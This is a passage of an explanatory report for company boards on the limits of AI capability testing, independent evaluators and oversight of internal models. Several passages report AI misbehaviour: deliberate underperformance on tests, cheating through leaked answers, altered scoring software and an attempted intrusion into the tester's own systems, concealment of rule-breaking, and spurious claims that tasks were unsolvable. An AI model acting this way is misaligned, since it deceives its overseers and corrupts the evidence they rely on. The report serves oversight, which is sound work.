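A larger budget does not always raise a model's score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recorded complete attempts and calculated what the score would have been if each had stopped earlier. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with budget, but very unevenly. On a test of defensive work, in which the model searches security records for signs of an attack, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. The model often spent the extra money on more searches after it had missed the key piece of evidence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a similar result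 for one unnamed model, which used up its tokens on Cybench without getting closer to a solution. A second model gave up long before it reached the limit, so a higher limit would not have helped it. AISI's healthcare tests also showed no gain from a larger budget. Its larger runs suggest that extra budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the effect of a larger budget depends on what the model was doing when its budget ran out. If the failed attempts were still making progress, the limit probably hid some ability. If the model had been repeating the same steps for hours, a different tool or method would probably help more than extra money. In either case, a score means little unless the budget is given with it. AISI gives the same advice, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated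 by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), and adds that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

### Refusals and broken tests

A model that refuses to attack a network scores the same as one that doesn't know how, so safety training can make a test understate a model's dangerous abilities. For *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, published in October 2025, AISI examined 6,390 records of attempts by nine models at 71 hacking puzzles. One model refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse filter in 30%. Several models often gave up on difficult puzzles, and about 30% of their messages claimed that the puzzle was unsolvable. Two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions told them to use one every turn.

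Refusals are less of an obstacle to an attacker than to a tester, because users sometimes find ways around them and someone who stole the model could train it not to refuse. This is why OpenAI's policy calls for testing a version that almost never refuses.

The test itself may also be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer-service test in which a model must help a simulated customer while following company policy. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed and, more tellingly, tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They had other AI models read the records of those attempts and checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking.

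That test uses a strict measure, an estimate of how often a model would succeed five times out of five. Across 13 models, the average was 20.8% on the original tasks and 40.0% after the faulty ones were removed. Some of that rise might reflect which tasks remained, but a model cannot be expected to pass a task whose official answer is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a scoring bug in METR's software tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading logs takes time and money, and the AI models that help with it make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading logs is still cheaper than running more tests, and more attempts would not have revealed a wrong answer key.

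*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a simple illustration of how small losses in a test add up. If nine separate aspects of the test, such as the tools, the reasoning setting and the instructions, each preserve 95% of a model's ability, the test as a whole captures 63%. At 90% each, it captures 39%. The calculation treats the nine losses as independent, which they are not, because a good harness can partly make up for a missing tool. The warning is still fair, because a testing team can do a respectable job on every item and miss a third of what the model can do.

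Gringras and Salahshoor mainly studied academic research, and their findings give directors reason to be cautious about relying on it for reassurance. Among 12,668 papers, the typical one tested a model well behind the best available at the time. Only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the studies, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

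### Extra training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. It belongs in a test of dangerous abilities because outsiders may be able to do it too. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy of a closed one.

Fine-tuning also appears to be the strongest way to bring out an ability that ordinary instructions miss. Testers of a normal model never learn how much they failed to find, so *The Elicitation Game* used models with a known hidden ability. The researchers trained these models to show the ability only when given a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, while showing the model a few solved examples or writing the opening words of its answer worked moderately well. Activation steering, which alters the signals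 inside a model while it runs, was not effective.

The result is awkward for companies because fine-tuning a large model for each dangerous ability takes much more time and money than writing clever instructions. A team under pressure before a launch will tend to write the instructions and skip the fine-tuning.

Some observers think the elicitation gap has shrunk in recent years because developers now train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. This training should bring out much of what a model can do on similar tasks. The argument is plausible, but it applies best to work with a clear measure of success and to budgets similar to those used in training. AISI's results suggest that a large budget can still raise scores, even on work that a model can check for itself.

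### Criticism of the companies' own tests

In 2025 critics of the major AI companies complained that the companies' published tests did a poor job of bringing out what their models could do, and that outsiders could not tell how poor. Their most effective example was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic reported between the two models.

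Anthropic replied that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may well be true, because the testers could have used different limits or scoring. But without a description of the differences, a reader cannot begin to judge whose scores are closer to what the model can do.

Google DeepMind's results give a cleaner comparison because the same company produced both scores. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to give the model several attempts, it got about 0.72. Both scores are correct. The first might be a sensible measure of how far a customer can rely on the model, but a company that wants to know whether a model could speed up AI research should care more about the second, because researchers can run a model several times and keep the best result.

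The models in these examples have long been overtaken, but the examples exposed a weakness in the explanations as much as in the scores. The critics also objected that companies announced that a model fell below a threshold without explaining what result would have convinced them otherwise. Directors are better placed than outside critics to get that explanation, because they can ask the company for it.

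### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying, but a model that recognises a test could hold back.

Researchers have some evidence that models can recognize tests and deliberately underperform on them, though it is patchier than the evidence on harnesses or budgets. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment and found that it could identify AISI by name and reconstruct part of the timeline of its research, despite countermeasures. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that a good result would count against it, so it should answer wrongly on purpose. In another recorded case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. These few cases do not establish how often this happens in the tests that companies use for their thresholds.

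A model that recognises it is being tested may still do its best. When this evaluation awareness distorts a test of ability, it lowers the score, because a model can easily choose to underperform but cannot score above its ability without cheating. More attempts would not correct this, because a model that held back in 30 attempts could hold back in 300.

Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect, and asking the model about it is a poor method. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that models that had broken the rules of a test did not consistently admit it, and that their written reasoning often left it out. That research concerned cheating, but there is no obvious reason to trust a model's account of its own effort more. In December 2025 AISI reported on an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, which suggests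 that no single method had become standard.

The password experiment suggests that extra training is still the most promising check. If fine-tuning on a few examples produces a sudden jump in performance, the model probably had the ability all along. However, the researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves, and a model that had developed it on its own might respond differently. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies the possibility that a model could recognise an attempt to bring out its abilities and go on concealing them during the training itself. Failing to find an ability after fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks it than failing after instructions alone, but it is not proof.

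### When a test flatters the model

A high score can also mislead if the model cheated. Every model that AISI examined for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching for published solutions or attacking systems outside the task. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own systems from outside and set off a security alert. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a score and believes that its published results contain no undetected cheating, though it is not certain. Cheating also seriously disrupted METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

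Leaked answers have the same effect. Kirgis and colleagues list models that found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs, looked up future versions of the code they were supposed to repair, or altered the scoring software to report success.

Good test results may also not carry over to real work. According to research that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming test. Breaking into a practice network likewise shows real skill, but it is weaker evidence that a model could break into a bank, because practice networks may have no one defending them.

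A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if somebody has checked the successes, and only for the task tested. A director who hears only warnings about hidden ability could approve expensive safeguards because of a score that came from a leaked answer key. A person reading the logs will notice both the refusals and crashes that make a score too low and the stolen answers that make it too high.

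When a model cheats on a hacking test by breaking into the scoring system, the cheating is itself hacking. Testers should not count it as solving the task, but the directors should still hear about it.

### What a director's adviser should ask

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A committee's technical adviser can ask the people who ran the tests for those assumptions one at a time, with questions like the ones below.

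| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which harness did you use, and what happened with a different one? | Names the harness, gives scores for at least one alternative and explains the difference | "We used the standard harness" |
| How many attempts did you make, and what success rate could still be true? | "None of 30, so anything up to about 10%" | "It failed every time" |
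| What was the budget, and were the failed attempts still making progress when it ran out? | Scores at several budgets, with a description of how the attempts ended | "Our normal limit" |
| How many failures were refusals, crashes or marking errors? | A count for each, from someone who read the logs | "The scoring is automatic" |
| Did you fine-tune the model for this ability? | Yes, with the result; or no, with the reason and how much doubt that leaves | "We test the model that we sell" |
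| How did you check whether it was holding back? | Describes a method and its limits | "We saw no sign of it" |
| Who checked the successes for cheating? | Names a person and gives the number of successes they threw out | "Our tests are secure" |
| What result would have changed your conclusion? | A figure that the team wrote down before the test | "We look at the whole picture" |

A good answer often makes the testers look worse. A team that reports four crashes, an untried tool and a budget it could not afford has examined its work, and the directors can decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. The adviser should worry more about an answer that reports no weaknesses. The adviser can also ask what the team would try next if it had to make the model succeed. Engineers usually have a list, and the company should probably have already tried any items on it that take little time or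 money.

Testers don't have time to do everything on the list for every ability. Fine-tuning, large budgets and hundreds of attempts would together take months, and the company may release its next model before the work is finished. The adviser can reasonably ask for every item on the list only when a score is near a threshold or a wrong answer would be especially dangerous.

In the invented case, the adviser learns that six of the 30 attempts crashed, the model refused in four, nobody used the better harness, and most of the remaining attempts were still making progress when the one-hour limit cut them off. The committee asks for a new run with the crash fixed, a version of the model that does not refuse, the better harness and a four-hour limit. It orders 60 attempts because that gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the true success rate is 5%. The model succeeds in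 four attempts, so its measured success rate is now 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 16%. Three of the four successes came after the first hour.

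## Getting a second opinion that does not depend on management

After the committee in the invented case asked better questions, a second round of tests raised the model's measured success rate on the defended network from zero to about 7%. But the same testers ran both rounds, and they still work for the chief executive. If they overlooked a way into the network the first time, they probably overlooked it again. For an independent check, directors can turn to auditors inside the company, an adviser of their own, outside testers and reviewers, or the company's other staff.

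### What bank supervisors mean by effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default, and the people who build a model tend to trust it. In their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to make sure their models faced "effective challenge". They meant criticism from people with the incentives to be objective, the knowledge to find a model's weaknesses and the influence to get it changed. Supervisors have since eased the guidance's demands, especially on smaller banks, so the 2011 text is useful for the idea but is a poor guide to the current rules.

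A critic can easily have two of these qualities without the third. The colleague who tried a better harness one afternoon was competent and had no obvious reason to hide the result, but had no influence over the report's contents. A distinguished professor on the board has influence but may never have run a capability evaluation.

A bank can also check its predictions by waiting a few years and comparing the defaults it expected with those that occurred. An AI company that underestimates a model's skill at cyberattacks may find out from an attack, so criticism of its estimates has to come earlier.

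### An audit team that reports to the board

Schuett argues that AI companies should copy a structure that most listed companies have. The staff who build the product manage its risks, specialists such as a safety team support and question them, and internal auditors check the work of both. The auditors take no part in the main business and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

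Internal auditors examine how a company manages risk, so they would not normally test a model themselves. In the invented case, they would compare the testers' notes with the Capabilities Report and find that the report left out three successes in five attempts with a better harness. They would also find the eight crashes. Internal audit is therefore a good remedy when accurate information exists in the company but is lost before it reaches the board. Schuett adds that auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

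Auditors are less help when everyone followed the rules and the answer was still wrong. Suppose a company requires 30 one-hour attempts with an approved harness. An auditor can confirm that the testers did this, even if the harness was poor and most attempts were still making progress when time ran out. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year that has the same limitation. The reviewers assess whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, and Anthropic specifies that they look at compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so directors can't learn from a clean result what a model can do.

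A good auditor can also ask whether the procedure could have found the ability. Schuett's definition of internal audit allows for this, because it covers whether a company's processes work as well as whether staff follow them. But an auditor who has never tried to get a model to perform better will struggle to judge a rule about elicitation.

In the research that Schuett cites, internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But those studies cover ordinary companies, and the association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to invest in audit. Schuett also warns that auditors slow the business down, that senior management can capture them, and that the benefit depends on how well they spot bad practice. Internal audit requires a permanent team and takes up the time of busy testers, who have to answer its questions.

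### A technical adviser or an expert director

An adviser helps with a narrower problem, which is that directors may have all the evidence and be unable to interpret it. A committee can hire someone who understands capability evaluations to question the testers and read the logs. The adviser does not have to read every log. In the committee's new run, the model failed 56 of 60 attempts. If the software had wrongly marked six of those 56 as failures, an adviser who read 10 of the 56 logs at random would have a 71% chance of finding at least one of the six, and one who read 20 would have a 94% chance.

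The adviser would find grading errors, refusals and stolen answers this way, but would learn little about a method that nobody tried. An experienced adviser may notice that a method is missing and recommend a new test, but someone else has to run it.

The board could instead appoint an expert as a director, as OpenAI did with Zico Kolter. An expert director has a vote and a legal right to the company's records, so management will find them harder to ignore than a consultant. But the expert then shares responsibility for the company's success, and the other directors may leave the subject to the expert. An adviser who reports only to the committee has less power but fewer conflicts of interest.

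Advisers cost little compared with the other options, perhaps a few weeks' fees for each major release. The greater difficulty is finding an independent one, since many of the people who know how to bring out a model's abilities work for AI companies, used to work for them or would like to. The committee should choose and pay the adviser itself, after asking about any shares in AI companies or job offers from them.

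### Outside testers

An external evaluator can run tests that an adviser can only recommend. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders to test the company's models.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new security weaknesses, which it at first thought attackers could not use. Further analysis showed that they could. Outsiders can also underestimate a problem, as this team would have if it had stopped at its first conclusion.

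It is less clear whether outsiders can bring out more of a model's ability than its developer can. The developer knows how it trained the model, can afford more computing power and usually has a better harness. It can also fine-tune the model or remove its refusals. Outsiders have no launch date to meet, and they may have specialist knowledge and experience testing other companies' models.

In two of the comparisons already described, METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while OpenAI's own settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Two cases are too few to show whether outside testers or companies more often get the higher score, but they do show that a director should not assume either has found the limit of what a model can do.

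An outsider can be useful without being better at testing than the developer. Suppose the company's testers have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and an outsider with less time has a 60% chance. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 18%. But if the outsider uses the company's test harness and instructions, the two will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that both miss the ability could stay close to 30%. A board therefore learns more from a weaker team with a different method than from a stronger one that repeats the company's work.

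In the invented case, the committee hires an outside tester, who makes 40 attempts on the defended network with her own harness. The model succeeds once, a rate of 2.5%, compared with 7% in the company's tests. It would be a mistake for the executives to present this as good news or to average the two results to get 5%. Her interval runs from under 1% to about 13%, so her result is compatible with the company's, and a weaker result does not cancel a stronger one. Her log also shows that the model got in through a program that the company's testers had not thought to attack, so the directors now know about two ways in.

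To make such comparisons, directors need to know how each side ran its test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its access to tools and the harness among the things that outside assessments increasingly need to disclose. A committee can make these disclosures a condition of paying for an assessment.

Outside testers find less when they have little time or get access late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and rules as on the model.

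METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing each participating company as a whole. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was due. It wrote a private report for each company and a public report that included only the confidential details the companies had approved. Directors of participating companies should ask for their company's private report.

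### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic relies partly on reviewers to check the reasoning in its Risk Reports, and its policy sets out in unusual detail who they can be. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must know how evaluations of dangerous abilities can mislead. Their organisation, the individuals who carry out the review and the people above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals who carry out the review also may not have family members or partners at the company. Anthropic rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies.

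Anthropic may remove material from the reviewers' copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, although it may divide the sections among several reviewers. It asks them for public comments within 30 days. They have to keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them. They also judge whether the company's redactions in the public version were justified.

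The review should catch weak arguments, missing evidence and excessive secrecy. It is less likely to correct a test score, because the reviewers' listed tasks don't include running new tests.

The review can also come too late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, so the reviewers' comments may arrive 37 days after the directors first saw it. By then, the executives will ordinarily have made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this in future.

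A full review is compulsory only if two conditions hold. Anthropic must have concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must leave out information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The board, the trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide that the second condition holds, but the first depends on the company's own view of what its model can do. If weak tests make a model appear to fall below the threshold, the company does not have to let outsiders check the report. The trust can request a review at any time, which is the best protection against this, but only if its members suspect a problem.

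### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to systems that outsiders do not normally see. OpenAI tried this from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and examined the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, some serious. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

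In about three weeks, two researchers found flaws that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers had not checked the fixes, so an obvious next step for the directors would have been to read the full report and ask someone other than the repair team to test the fixes.

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Access depends on the task and may include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and saved versions of a model from different stages of training.

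| Organisation | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement |
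| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The four are mainly studying how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards and tests would catch misbehaviour, rather than what a model can do. Their work still bears on capability evaluations, since a model that works against its developers could hold back in a test. But a board that wants a second opinion on, say, a cyberattack score will have to arrange it separately. Mowshowitz, who has collected the terms of the agreements, says none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

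Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. The nonprofit lab will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many records from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

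Apollo's position is similar. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove passages from its reports on the same terms. Apollo may publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

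Critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objected that none of the evaluators can read Slack, the staff messaging system, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff beyond those it has approved in advance.

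Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say over much of it. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

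By early December the dispute involved the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. According to Elbadil's Arabic-language report, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee replied that the part in question was the whole training run of the company's next frontier model.

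Both descriptions could be accurate. A complete record of one model's training is a lot of material, but it cannot show how models behave while OpenAI's staff are using them, which Apollo had also planned to study.

Limits on what evaluators may publish matter to the public, but much less to a board that can read the full findings. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Limits on what evaluators may see affect directors as much as anyone, because evaluators can't report evidence they never had. Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee, which gives directors a chance to fix this while the work is still going on. The committee would do well to insist on both arrangements with the other three.

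### A channel for staff

The colleague with the better harness could have corrected the board's picture of the model's abilities in five minutes. Staff often know what a test missed, and asking them takes almost no effort. Von Arx makes this point about interviews, in which employees help outsiders notice what they have overlooked.

Companies' reporting channels are mostly for wrongdoing. At Anthropic, staff can report a possible breach of the safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But a weak test may not break any rule, so before each major release a committee could also ask everyone who worked on the model what they think it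 can do that the tests did not show. The answers should go to the committee or its adviser without passing through management.

Some of the answers staff give will be wrong, and a few may come from people with a grievance. Anonymity is weak in a small team, where everybody knows who tried the other harness. Staff will also judge the channel by what happens to colleagues who speak to outsiders. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the apparent reason was improper sharing of information with outside collaborators. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage others either way. Directors who depend on a staff channel should find out for themselves why such people left.

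### Capture, secrecy and delay

Management can influence the result of each option to some degree. A chief executive may control the auditors' budget, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. Outside firms can also have close ties to a developer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to press reports that Mowshowitz relays. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but a company that a developer has tried to buy, and whose findings mainly serve that developer's researchers, is closer to a contractor than to an auditor. A board can reduce management's influence by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from its own budget and fixing the terms of access before anyone knows the results.

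AI companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, but practical precautions deal with much of this risk. CNA reports that the METR and Redwood researchers worked under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. Such precautions protect the company without limiting what evaluators can examine, so directors should be more sceptical when the company cites confidentiality as a reason to leave a whole model or team out of the review.

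Delay is harder to avoid. An adviser can read a sample of logs in days, but Anthropic's reviewers have 30 days, and Apollo's work will take four months. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a study as long as Apollo's could finish after the next report is out. Long studies are better suited to judging a company's methods, which change more slowly than its models. For a single release, the committee usually has time to consult an adviser, put a question to staff and commission a short outside test. It has a strong case for waiting longer when a score is close to a threshold or a mistake would have serious consequences.

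Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Directors can give the findings more weight by delaying a release until they have read them. They can also make sure that outside checks do not depend on the company's own estimate of a model's capabilities. Anthropic's compulsory review and OpenAI's invitations to outside testers both largely depend on that estimate. After the company has judged which models are below a threshold, a committee could choose, say, one in four of them at random for an outside test. The company's own testers would then have a reason to look harder at every model, because any of them might be chosen.

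## Keeping the board up to date on models used inside the company

A committee that wants to pick models at random for an outside test needs a list of every model the company has. Released models are easy to list, but models that only staff can use are harder to track because they change faster and appear in fewer reports.

### Why companies use models before releasing them

When a company finishes training a model, its engineers want to use it to write software and run experiments, since it is probably better than their current one. Customers get it later, because the company first needs protections against misuse by outsiders.

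Internal use also helps a company find faults. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore recommends starting with a small group of users whom the company can watch, and widening access later.

Staff use of a model is in some ways riskier than its release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November post on managing risk, reports that staff can give internal models access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its infrastructure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

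One of these risks could make the board's information less accurate. Anthropic warns that an AI system in heavy use at an AI company could interfere with how the company trains later models and with the evidence about their safety. If staff use the current model to write tests for the next one or to summarise its logs, what the directors learn about the next model depends partly on how well the current one behaves. Such interference would be hard to detect, because the model might also have altered the evidence of it.

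Outside checks can also come after internal use has begun. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked companies whether outsiders had finished their safety tests before staff began to use a model widely. One company answered that outsiders had finished only some of the tests by then, including those for hacking ability, and another answered that they had finished afterwards (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

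### How long a model can wait for a report

Anthropic publishes its reporting schedule, so outsiders can work out the longest delay it allows. Under the policy version that took effect in July 2026, a Risk Report comes out every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

A report includes every model that Anthropic has released by the coverage date. It includes an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. The company considers the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems acts against its developers' intentions, and the risk that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up dramatically. At a minimum, the reports include any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

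Suppose a company with the same rules sets a coverage date of 1 January and publishes its report on 31 January. Staff start using a new model on 2 January, one day too late for the report. The next report is due by 31 July, so almost seven months can pass before a report fully describes the model. A report may mention developments after its coverage date, but Anthropic does not promise that this information will be complete.

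In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of about 3.4 (2^(7/4)) in seven months, so if the best model in January could complete a 10-hour task, the best model at the end of July could complete a 34-hour one. This growth comes from newer models, so by July the staff might have replaced the January model with one that no Risk Report has described either.

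On a six-month publishing cycle, a model that the company has recognised as riskier waits at most seven months. A model that arrives at a random moment waits about four months on average. Publishing every three months would reduce the longest wait to about four months, in which task length would double.

Directors may learn about internal models before the next Risk Report. Executives can brief them privately at any time, and Anthropic must regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust on training and capability evaluations. Outsiders can't see these briefings, so they can't tell whether a seven-month gap ever occurs. But a director who has only the latest Risk Report can't be sure it describes the models staff are using today.

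Anthropic also promises that the next report will discuss decisions made between reports to use riskier models internally, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. That helps directors judge the executives' record, but it comes too late for them to ask for more caution in those decisions.

### A deadline that depends on the company's own finding

Anthropic has a faster procedure for urgent cases. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be long after staff began using the model. In the example above, the deadline would vary as follows.

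| When the company concludes that the January model is significantly riskier | Deadline for an analysis | Growth in task length since 2 January |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day of use | 1 February | 1.2 times |
| After three months of use | 2 May | 2 times |
| On 1 July, while preparing the next Risk Report | 31 July | 3.4 times |
| Never | None while the model stays internal | Depends on when the company releases it |

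The last row shows that the rule is circular, because staff must analyze a model only after they find that it is more capable. If they test it with a poor harness and it scores low, they also have no deadline for a closer look. The regular Risk Report does not solve the problem, because an internal model is included only after the same kind of finding. The wait can therefore be longer than seven months, since a model that staff underestimate could stay out of every Risk Report until the company releases it.

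OpenAI's policy has a similar weakness. It calls for safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical level, so the company must first determine that the model has reached that level.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a trigger that depended less on test scores. From October 2024, it called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements to a model after its initial training. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold. Staff can estimate effective compute without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

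A trigger of this kind adjusts to the pace of progress, unlike a fixed six-month schedule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the pace doubles, which Anthropic illustrates as 81-fold growth a year, the same increase takes less than four months.

The July 2026 version has no such trigger. Restoring the trigger would not tell directors what a model can do, and it would miss gains that come from a better harness. But it would require someone to test the model again even if the last score was reassuring.

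### Why Anthropic lengthened its schedule

Frequent testing can make evaluations less thorough, as Anthropic found under its first policy, which required them every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that the extra days had let staff improve their elicitation and produce better evaluations. It extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It introduced the coverage date in July 2026 for a similar reason, so that staff would not have to work last-minute changes into a report meant to be thorough.

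Anthropic benefits from a lighter schedule, so directors have some reason to be sceptical of its explanation. But the explanation is consistent with what makes tests fail, and if the board received four rushed results a year, each could falsely reassure it.

The argument applies to difficult capability evaluations, but not to simpler facts about internal use, such as which models staff are using, how many people use them, what systems the models can reach and whether anyone is monitoring them. A company could update a list of these facts every week without rushing any tests.

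### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI had several serious incidents with unreleased models in 2026. The public does not know when the company's directors learned of any of them, but the record shows when other people knew, and therefore what a director could have found out by asking.

Around May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, they saw behaviour that the company's evaluations had not detected.

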